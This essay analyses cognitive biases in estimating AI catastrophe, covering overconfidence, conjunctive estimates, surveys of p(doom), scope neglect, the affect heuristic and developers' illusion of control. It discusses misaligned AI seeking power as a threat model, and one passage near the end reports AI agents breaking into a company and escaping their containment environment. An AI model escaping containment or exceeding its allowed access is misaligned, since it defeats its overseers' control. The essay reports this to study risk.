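Even people who have a settled belief tend to hold it too firmly. In a study that Yudkowsky describes, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. For each question, people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside these ranges, but 42.6% did. When the researchers explained the problem to a new group and gave them practice with feedback, 19% still fell outside. Anchoring may be part of the cause, since people who start from a best guess and move outwards will stop too soon in both directions.

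Alpert and Raiffa's results give anyone who is 99% sure about the future of AI reason to doubt that confidence, whether they expect survival or disaster. The results don't show that a stated 2% chance of extinction is really 42.6%, because the study measured how people set ranges for quantities such as population figures, not how often their predictions of catastrophe came true.

The usual remedy for overconfidence, giving a wider range, is also less helpful for an event that either happens or doesn't, because lowering the probability of survival raises the probability of catastrophe. A sceptic can add that we are rightly very confident about many things, such as that a particular lottery ticket will lose. Whether AI catastrophe is similarly unlikely depends on how many separate things have to happen first and how many different ways it could come about, both of which people are bad at judging.

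### Many steps and many routes

Adding details to a story makes it less probable, but often makes it seem more probable. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the suspension must occur whenever both events do. Judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people made this error less often when asked how many people out of a hundred fitted each description.

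A novelist's account of an AI that invents a virus, bribes a laboratory to make it and then builds robots to replace its victims may therefore be more convincing than the bare claim that AI will kill everyone, even though it is less likely to be true. The same applies to a detailed account of how insurers, regulators and customers will keep AI safe, compared with the bare claim that AI will be safe.

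People make the opposite error when any one of several events would be enough. Maya Bar-Hillel tested both errors with bets on coloured marbles. In one bet, people won if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. In another, they had to draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. In a third, they had to draw red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red.

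The chance of winning the seven-in-a-row bet is 0.9⁷, or 48%. In the third bet, the chance of missing every time is also 0.9⁷, so the chance of at least one red marble is 52%. Most people nonetheless preferred the 48% bet to the simple 50% bet, and the 50% bet to the 52% one. Tversky and Kahneman explained this as anchoring, in which people start from the 90% or 10% chance of a single draw and adjust too little.

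For AI, this means that an argument with seven necessary steps can seem convincing when each step seems 90% likely, even though at least one step will probably fail. Seven separate dangers can also seem unlikely when each has only a 10% chance, even though at least one will probably occur.

The second calculation requires the dangers to be independent. Suppose seven companies each have a 10% chance of losing control of a powerful system. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 52%. If they all use the same methods, and so succeed or fail together, it is 10%. Real companies copy one another's methods but differ in how careful they are, so the chance should lie between 10% and 52%.

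### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 Carlsmith broke the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build advanced AI that plans and pursues goals | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
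| Some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was therefore about 5%, though he raised it to more than 10% the following year. The breakdown is useful because it lets critics say where they disagree. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can lower the third number and see how much the final estimate changes.

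Yudkowsky objects that an author can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. People are reluctant to put any stage near 100%, so each added stage lowers the overall estimate. They also overlook other routes to the same result and don't fully imagine how the world would differ if the earlier stages had already happened. His example is a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump's win cannot by itself prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has cleared three hurdles usually has strengths that will help him clear the fourth.

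Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each number is the probability of that step given all the earlier ones: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If the steps are independent, their ordinary probabilities are enough. Carlsmith used conditional probabilities, so his arithmetic is sound, but people dispute whether anyone can estimate them well.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a disaster needs three steps. Each step has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, which averages to 50%. Someone who multiplies these averages gets 0.5³, or 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or about 36.5%. Once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the chance of the second step rises from 50% to 82%. A forecaster who leaves it at 50% ignores the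 evidence from the first step.

The method can also exaggerate the danger. Survival also has necessary steps, such as developers finding a way to align their systems, every major company using it, and nobody stealing and misusing the results. If an author divides disaster into seven steps and gives each a 70% chance, the probability of doom is about 8%, but dividing survival the same way makes it about 92%. Forecasters can check their estimates by dividing both outcomes and seeing whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. If they don't, the forecaster has contradicted herself, and her answer depends largely on which outcome she chooses to divide.

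### What recent surveys asked

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI. That October, 2,778 researchers answered it. Some of them estimated the chance that future AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in an equally lasting and serious way. Kestin and Soares report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's.

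Critics suspect that people who already feared AI were more willing to reply. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed pessimists did not produce the result. The format problem remains, however, and people who had hardly thought about the subject may be especially likely to pick a convenient number. AI Impacts discusses the worry that someone who writes 5% may mean something like 0.01%, and recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

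For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers in the summer of 2024 what worried them most, and chose not to ask for probabilities. They argue that demanding a number treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Another 4% gave answers about alignment and control, some of which could concern the same danger. The most common worry, malicious use by people, came from about 11%. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed answers from about 4% of the people they invited.

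Later surveys covered narrower groups. Kestin and Soares asked the audience of a public event at Harvard a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. People who work on existential risk answered a similar question before a summit in February 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors from six leading AI conferences and journals; 15% responded | Probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
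| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers; about 4% of those invited | The one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | People who chose to attend the event | Adapted from AI Impacts | Mean 50.5% before the event |
| Existential-risk summit, 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

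The highest figures come from people who chose to attend an event about the danger or to work on it. They may have studied the danger more closely than most, but people who found the arguments weak would mostly have stayed away. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were a similar group, many of them early in AI careers. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

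Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result doesn't measure their p(doom), because a researcher could hold that view with a p(doom) of 50% or of 1%, depending on how bad she thought a delay would be.

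Answers to a careful question can still be reported in a misleading way. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed each of several scenarios. In its report, the institute first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's announcement. The institute now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario. An expert could give that answer because she sees a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, or because she is sure that progress will be moderate and that about a quarter of the panel will call it rapid anyway.

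## Why larger death tolls do not feel proportionately worse

To judge the risk of a catastrophe, people need some sense of how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. Scope neglect is the tendency to judge or feel a harm to be almost equally bad however many are affected. Someone with this bias may know that one disaster would kill a thousand times as many people as another, yet be only slightly more motivated to prevent it.

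### Birds and drinking water

The best-known example is a survey about saving birds. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected officials to use surveys to put a price on the damage, and it paid economists to investigate whether such surveys work. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed about 1,200 shoppers at two malls in and near Atlanta. The shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that covering the ponds with wire nets would save them but raise the price of oil products and most other goods. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year for the nets.

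A third of the shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a third read 20,000, and a third read 200,000. On average, the groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in all three. These figures exclude about 29% of the answers, mostly from people who gave no number or objected to paying at all. William Desvousges, who led the work, had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

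The answers do not show whether people cared too little about 200,000 birds or too much about 2,000. If each of the roughly 90 million US households at the time had paid $25 to save 2,000 birds, the country would have spent more than a million dollars per bird, so the answers for 2,000 birds seem to be the excessive ones.

A similar but weaker pattern appears when human lives are at stake. Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, describe a survey in Herrin, an Illinois town of about 10,000 people. Chlorine kills germs in drinking water but also creates chemicals that slightly raise the risk of cancer decades later. Interviewers asked residents how much more they would pay on their water bills for a filter to remove these chemicals. According to Yudkowsky, when the risk was raised about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the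 average amount residents would pay rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

### Why the number might have so little effect

Kahneman and two colleagues suggested in 1999 that the question about birds makes people picture a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and that how they feel about this picture determines how much they pay. The same picture comes to mind for 2,000 birds or 200,000. They called this valuation by prototype, a form of the affect heuristic, in which people substitute an overall feeling for a judgement. Someone who hears that AI might kill a million people could likewise picture the same few frightened faces as someone who hears that it might kill everyone.

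Another idea, from Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, is that people pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing. A donor may need to give $25 to feel she has done her part, whatever the size of the problem. A related proposal is that people set aside a certain amount for "the environment" in general and state that amount when asked about wildlife or lakes.

Under another explanation, psychophysical numbing, the number of deaths has some influence on how people feel. Studies of the senses have found that people respond to ratios more than to absolute differences, and psychophysical numbing extends this rule to human lives. A second candle noticeably brightens a room lit by one, but nobody notices one more among a hundred. If people respond to deaths in this way, going from 10 deaths to 100 feels like about as large an increase as going from 10 million to 100 million, although the first adds 90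 deaths and the second adds 90 million. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues reported evidence of psychophysical numbing in 1997. Both explanations can be true, with the mental picture producing most of the feeling and the number adding a little.

### Extending the water figures to larger tolls

The figures from Herrin can illustrate how weakly people might respond to a very large death toll. Suppose the value people put on preventing deaths grows as the number of deaths raised to some power *a*. The payment quadrupled when the risk rose 600-fold, so 600ᵃ = 4 and *a* is about 0.22. People would then value preventing 100 times as many deaths 100^0.22, or about 2.8, times as highly. On this formula, they would value saving all eight billion people less than three times as highly as saving 80 million.

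This is a very long extrapolation, and it seems to start from a wrong number. In their own account of the survey, Carson and Mitchell state the risks per 100,000 people and give the smaller one as 0.04. The larger risk was therefore about 61 times the smaller, not 600 times, which raises the exponent to 0.34. Their equations for all six risks in the survey give exponents between 0.36 and 0.63, which would make a hundredfold larger toll worth between 5 and 18 times as much.

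Even these better figures are based on tiny risks. A rate of 2.43 deaths per 100,000 means about one death in Herrin every four years, and the interviewers compared removing that risk to cutting a lifetime's smoking from 65 cigarettes to 11. People's responses to such small differences are a poor guide to how they respond to billions of deaths.

### Whether people should pay in proportion

Few families could afford to pay in strict proportion to the number of birds saved. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 a year to save 200,000. Economists also expect each further improvement to be worth less than the one before, and Carson and Mitchell read their results as confirming this. But a tight budget cannot explain why the median shopper offered the same $25 regardless of the number of birds, since most people who can spare $25 could spare $30.

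The payments were also hypothetical. In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study, Kevin Boyle, one of its researchers, cites a review of 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they paid when real money was involved. The typical overstatement was 35%. This suggests that some people treated the question as a chance to express support for wildlife, which need not depend on the number of birds. Overstatement alone does not explain the bird results, though, because if all three groups had overstated their payments by the same proportion, their true payments would have been just as similar.

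A more serious problem is that each shopper saw only one number, and few people know whether 20,000 is a lot of waterfowl without another number to compare it with. The survey also gave the deaths as a share of the region's 8.5 million birds, which helped somewhat, but it described the three shares as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". A shopper who cared about the survival of the population rather than about each bird could reasonably regard all three as minor losses.

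The economist Richard Carson has repeatedly disputed the claim that people ignore scope. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), he blames much of the evidence on poor surveys, in which respondents misunderstand what they would be buying or doubt that they would get it. Critics of these surveys had said that few studies tested the claim on separate groups of people, but Carson found more than 30 such tests and argued that insensitivity is not the typical result. He also reexamined Kahneman's finding that Toronto residents would pay "only slightly" more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province. Kahneman had published a graph but no statistical test, and Carson read the graph as showing that people would pay 50% more. Carson and Mitchell's *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys* (1995), which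 Yudkowsky cites for the water figures, likewise denied that respondents had ignored the size of the benefit. In Herrin, 87% of residents would pay nothing to remove the smallest risk, compared with 58% for the risk 61 times larger.

Carson's criticism is convincing against the claim that numbers have no effect, but less convincing as evidence that they have enough effect. A 50% higher payment for all the lakes in a province is still a weak response, though Carson points out that economic theory predicts only that the larger benefit should be worth more, not how much more.

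### Parfit's comparison

Researchers can avoid the problem of budgets by asking people which outcome is worse instead of asking for money. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He predicted most people would see a greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99% than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because humanity could recover from the first but the second would also destroy its future.

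Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction in a set of studies with 2,507 people, drawn from the British public, the American public and students at Oxford. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe that kills either 80% or 100% of the world's population, choosing 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, 80% dead and 100% dead from best to worst. In the British group that read this basic version, 83% ranked no catastrophe as best and 100% dead as worst. Participants who gave that ranking then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

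Other participants read one of four altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it made 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but killed nobody. In the third, participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and go on to a long future. In the last, humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was the greater one.

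| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction held in all three samples, but the result isn't scope neglect in the ordinary sense. With eight billion people alive, the catastrophe that kills 80% causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds another 1.6 billion. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should therefore say that the first 80% makes the greater difference. Most participants answered as if they were counting deaths and leaving out the future.

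Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because sympathy for the victims draws attention to the immediate harm. People feel less sympathy for zebras, so they find it easier to think about the loss of the species. This is plausible, but people may also be used to thinking of animals as species because conservation campaigns present them that way. The infertility version provides weaker support, because it roughly doubled the British figure, to 47%, but the smaller American increase could have been due to chance.

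The reminder had a large effect for such a short text. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the study, Schubert concluded that ordinary people's views on the subject may be "relatively unstable", partly because most have not thought about it much. The reminder may also have worked because it hinted at what the researchers considered important, and because it corrected anyone who had assumed that civilisation could never recover from losing 80% of its people.

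The last column of the table comes from a separate study of 71 people recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and similar groups. All of them named existential risk as their most important cause. Their answers could mean that seeing extinction as uniquely bad leads people to work against it, or that the participants had learned Parfit's argument from others in the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism helped fund *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), but the researchers published their data and registered the plans for their two largest studies in advance.

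### Mistake or moral disagreement

In a talk about this research, Schubert (2018) distinguished Parfit's prediction about what people would say from his moral view that extinction is uniquely bad. The survey confirms the prediction, but it cannot show that the moral view is correct.

How much worse extinction is than the death of 80% of humanity depends heavily on how much it matters if people who could have lived never do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given 10¹⁶ as a conservative estimate of how many people could live in the future, more than a million for every person now alive. If those lives count as much as ours, extinction is vastly worse. If they don't count at all, the last 20% adds a quarter as many deaths as the first 80%.

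Some philosophers think that people who would never be born because of extinction don't count. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that we have a moral duty to make people happy but no duty to create more happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but nobody is harmed by never being born. David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Critics point to cases such as a child who would have a short life of constant pain. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create that child. If these philosophers agree, they have to explain why possible misery counts against creating a life when possible happiness doesn't count in favour.

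Ordinary people also seem unsure whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence. In a preliminary study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans this question, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Those who agreed that the world becomes better were somewhat more likely to think human extinction is bad.

People who see a greater difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead than between 80% dead and extinction have not necessarily made a mistake. The best evidence that some have is the effect of reminding them about future generations. People who had rejected the importance of future generations on principle should not change their minds when reminded of them. But the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad was 27 percentage points higher with the reminder, which suggests that roughly a quarter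 of participants would otherwise have overlooked something they cared about. The half who still disagreed after the reminder may have had a considered objection.

Promising people a very good future is harder to interpret as correcting a mistake, because it changes the facts they are judging. Americans in the preliminary study expected the future to be only about as good as the present. Someone with that expectation can reasonably value the future less than someone who has just read that it will contain no wars or sadness.

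People who reject Parfit's view still have a strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the deaths of eight billion people would be the worst disaster in history even without counting future generations.

### How likely extinction must be before it comes first

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants. The same people put the actual chance at 5% and 15%, though answers in percentages can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When another group of Americans ranked eight issues, extinction risk came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above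 transport and car crashes.

In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%. People evidently respond more to a disaster's size when they can compare it with a smaller one, as critics of the bird study would expect. But the response was still far from proportional. Humanity is about 8,000 times as large as the city, so someone who required an 8% risk for the city would require a 0.001% risk for humanity if only the number of deaths mattered.

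The comparison with the city also made no detectable difference to how participants would divide limited resources between extinction and problems such as healthcare. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size, but this made no detectable difference to how they would divide resources either. The lesson did unexpectedly lower estimates of the chance of extinction this century, with a median of 5% among those who took it, compared with 12% among those who did not.

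Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, whatever they believe about the odds and the stakes. People may also think those who are suffering now deserve help more, or doubt that spending more would reduce the risk by much. Over 90% of participants in one of the surveys thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but the researchers did not ask how large a reduction they expected. The questions also covered extinction in general, with AI as only one example, so they did not measure how people would rank the danger from AI alone.

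### Extinction as a story

Yudkowsky noticed that people discuss extinction more calmly than the destruction of Paris. He suggests that a large enough disaster makes them think differently, and that they may judge the end of the world as they would judge a story, in which a sad ending is a matter of taste. He describes people who would never hurt a child, yet who respond to the idea of extinction by saying that perhaps the human species doesn't deserve to survive.

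His evidence is anecdotal, but surveys by Coleman and colleagues confirm that some people talk this way. Between 6% and 9% of participants said human extinction within the next century would be good, and another 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. But we can't tell from these answers how people arrived at them. A participant might sincerely believe that humans cause more suffering than they prevent, which is a moral position rather than a sign of detachment.

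An experiment could separate the two by asking one group to rate how bad "human extinction" would be and another to rate the same event with a reminder that the dead would include their own family and everyone in their town. If detachment is common, the second group should rate the event as much worse. Detachment is unlikely to be universal, because the Americans in Schubert and colleagues' preliminary study gave an average of 6 out of 7 when asked how strongly they felt that human extinction needs to be prevented.

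## How feelings about a technology shape its perceived danger

In the 1970s Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths each hazard caused. The other two groups also thought nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year, so their rankings must have depended on something else.

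### Dread and unfamiliarity

Researchers asked people to rate each hazard on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether science understands it, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Hazards that people considered uncontrollable, for example, also tended to be rated as fatal and involuntary. Slovic found that most of the qualities fell into two groups. He called the first "dread risk", which covers uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic harm. The second, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread risk predicted how risky people thought a hazard was better than unknown risk did.

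More recent work links perceived risk more to dread than to unfamiliarity. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. Nine qualities of the kind Slovic used accounted for about 82% of the differences in average perceived risk, and a single group of these qualities, centred on dread, accounted for most of that. The second group mattered barely more than the third, fourth or fifth, and newness was not clearly separate from dread.

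In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards on scales from 1 to 7.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and logins | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
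| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

The workers rated generative AI the second least risky hazard, although it was by far the least familiar and the fourth most dreaded. Those who dreaded it more rated it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but unfamiliarity had almost no correlation with its perceived risk (−0.05). These results don't support the common assumption that people fear AI because it is new.

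The questionnaire described generative AI as software that creates text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT as an example. Workers choose to use such tools and can close them. If a superintelligence escaped human control, nobody could opt out of its effects or switch it off, and it might kill everyone. Such a system ought to score much higher on dread than ChatGPT does, but neither study included questions about one.

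### How benefits lower judged risks

One explanation for how people rate a technology's risks and benefits is the affect heuristic, in which they judge both from one overall good or bad feeling about it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this on 213 University of Oregon students in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Depending on the group, all three texts described high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks.

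The high-benefit text explained that nuclear power does not rely on imported oil and could meet growing demand for electricity. It mentioned neither accidents nor waste, so it gave students no direct reason to change their view of the risks. But if students judged risks and benefits from a general feeling, a text that made nuclear power more attractive should also make it seem safer. The ratings mostly moved as predicted. For instance, the low-risk text lowered nuclear power's average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

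Individual students' ratings were less consistent than the averages. When a text shifted the rating it addressed in the intended direction, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and did not change in 31%.

In a separate experiment, 54 Australian students rated 23 items, and about half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each. People in a hurry would be expected to rely more on a shortcut. The researchers checked, item by item, whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The average correlation was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. When the researchers compared the items within each student's own ratings, the correlations were −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference was only borderline significant. Yudkowsky's claim that time pressure "greatly increased"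 the link therefore depends on which analysis is used.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the texts on a much larger sample of 1,552 people in the United States and Britain.

| Text described | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk fell by 0.62 |
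| Low benefit | Risk fell by 0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The exception was the low-benefit texts, which made the technologies seem less useful but not more dangerous. This may be because people sense that a useless and dangerous technology would seldom survive, since nobody would want it and governments would ban it.

Neither experiment showed that feelings caused the changes. Some participants may have thought they were being asked how risky the technology was after allowing for its benefits. Others may have reasoned that a country would not depend on a technology unless it was reasonably safe. That is a sensible guess about natural gas, which regulators have watched for decades, but a poor one about an AI system that nobody has built yet.

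For advanced AI, usefulness and danger could easily increase together. A system that can design a new medicine has much of the knowledge needed to design a poison, and one that can run a business unsupervised for a month can also do a month's damage before anyone checks. Someone who hears about the medicine and the business may still conclude that AI is safer. This is the high-benefit case, which did replicate, though the shift was a modest 0.62 on a ten-point scale, too small to make a terrified person indifferent.

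Surveys about AI fit the same pattern. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) found that people who see more social value in AI tend to see less social risk. When Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, asked about 16 worries, from job losses to plagiarism, one factor dominated the answers. A single feeling about AI would produce that result, but so would a belief about how powerful AI will become, because a more powerful AI could make most of the 16 problems worse.

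Roy-Stang and Davies predict that if two AI systems caused the same harm, people would be more concerned about the one they already disliked. An experiment could test this by describing the same accident twice and changing only what people had read about the system beforehand.

Yudkowsky reports making this mistake himself. When he first compared future technologies, he expected the smallest benefits from biotechnology, more from nanotechnology and the most from AI. He worried more about an engineered virus than about the misuse of nanotechnology, and he felt "not the least anxiety" about AI. After he studied the subject in detail, his ranking of the benefits stayed about the same, but his ranking of the dangers reversed. He now thinks one should expect benefits and dangers to rise together, because a more powerful technology can do more good and more harm. This is one man's recollection,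 and a sceptic could say that his first opinion was right.

He compares his experience with a study of financial analysts by Yoav Ganzach. For unfamiliar stocks, the analysts expected higher returns to come with lower risk, as if each stock were simply good or bad. For stocks they knew, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk. Economic theory predicts the second pattern, because investors pay extra for safety, which reduces their return.

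Expertise in AI may not work the same way. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) found that AI experts saw more benefit and less risk in AI than the public did. This may be because they know more about it, or because they like it more, having chosen to spend their careers on it. Financial analysts can check their views against decades of share prices, but AI experts have no comparable record for systems that don't exist yet.

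### Familiarity, optimism and control among developers

The people who decide whether to build and release an AI system know it well and have a stake in its success. In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, Critch named three effects that could make them too confident that it is safe.

The first is the mere-exposure effect. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed students invented words and Chinese-like characters up to 25 times, then told them these were adjectives and asked how good or bad the meanings were. The more often the students had seen one, the better they thought its meaning was. Later experiments have mostly confirmed the effect, but a 2017 review by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises at first and then falls as repetition continues. Someone who has read thousands of a model's answers may therefore like it less than they once did.

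If developers come to like their system, the affect heuristic could lead them to see less risk in it. The decision to release a system is the one most exposed to this bias, if the team that spent a year building it also judges whether its test results are good enough. A laboratory could check for the bias by giving the same results, without the system's name, to reviewers who have never used it. If the reviewers are consistently more worried than the team, the team's familiarity with the system may be one reason, but its ambition or better understanding of the tests may also explain the difference.

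The second effect is optimism bias, the belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to similar people. In 1980, Neil Weinstein asked more than 250 American students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 life events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were less likely to experience bad events, such as a heart attack, and more likely to experience good ones, such as getting a good job. Many later studies found the same, and Critch cites two reviews of them.

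It is less certain how much of this is a mistake. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that for a rare misfortune, most people are at below-average risk. Suppose 5% of a class will get some disease and everyone can foresee who. The average risk is 5%, and the 95% who will stay healthy are right to say that theirs is lower. A survey would make the class look overly optimistic even though nobody had made an error.

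The Italian workers showed the usual pattern of rating themselves less at risk than their peers. Carbone and colleagues asked them to rate their risk from digital threats compared with people of the same age and IT expertise, from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). Workers outside IT averaged −0.56, and those in IT averaged −1.12. The IT workers also reported safer habits online, which may justify some of their confidence, but they had been asked to compare themselves with people who had the same expertise.

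This kind of optimism does not fully apply to extinction, which would kill the developer and her peers alike. But she could still think her own system is safer than her competitors' systems, and this could affect the decision to race. A laboratory's leaders might reason that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it should be them because they are the most careful. If five laboratories all follow this reasoning, at least four are wrong about being the most careful, and their race leaves less time for safety work than any of them would want.

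The third effect is the illusion of control. In a 1975 experiment, Ellen Langer sold office workers one-dollar lottery tickets, letting some choose their ticket and handing the others theirs. Before the draw, she asked what they would sell the ticket for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96, although choosing a ticket did not change the chance of winning. A 1996 review that Critch cites combined 53 experiments on the illusion and found an overall effect. In 2011, however, Francesca Gino and colleagues found that people who had a lot of control tended to underestimate it. These findings suggest that people judge their own control poorly, and overestimate it mainly when they have little.

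Critch considers this bias especially relevant because the disaster he fears is, by definition, a loss of control. The bias could distort decisions about how much access to give a system. An engineer who has stopped hundreds of test runs with a keystroke may connect the next model to the internet, confident that she can stop that one too. She is usually right about current systems, though the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had already left the environment meant to contain them.

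*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts on whether "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to check), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about the problem may have weakened an illusion that people can always turn an AI off, but researchers who already doubted this would also have had more reason to read about oversight.

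### Why superintelligence does not cause more fear

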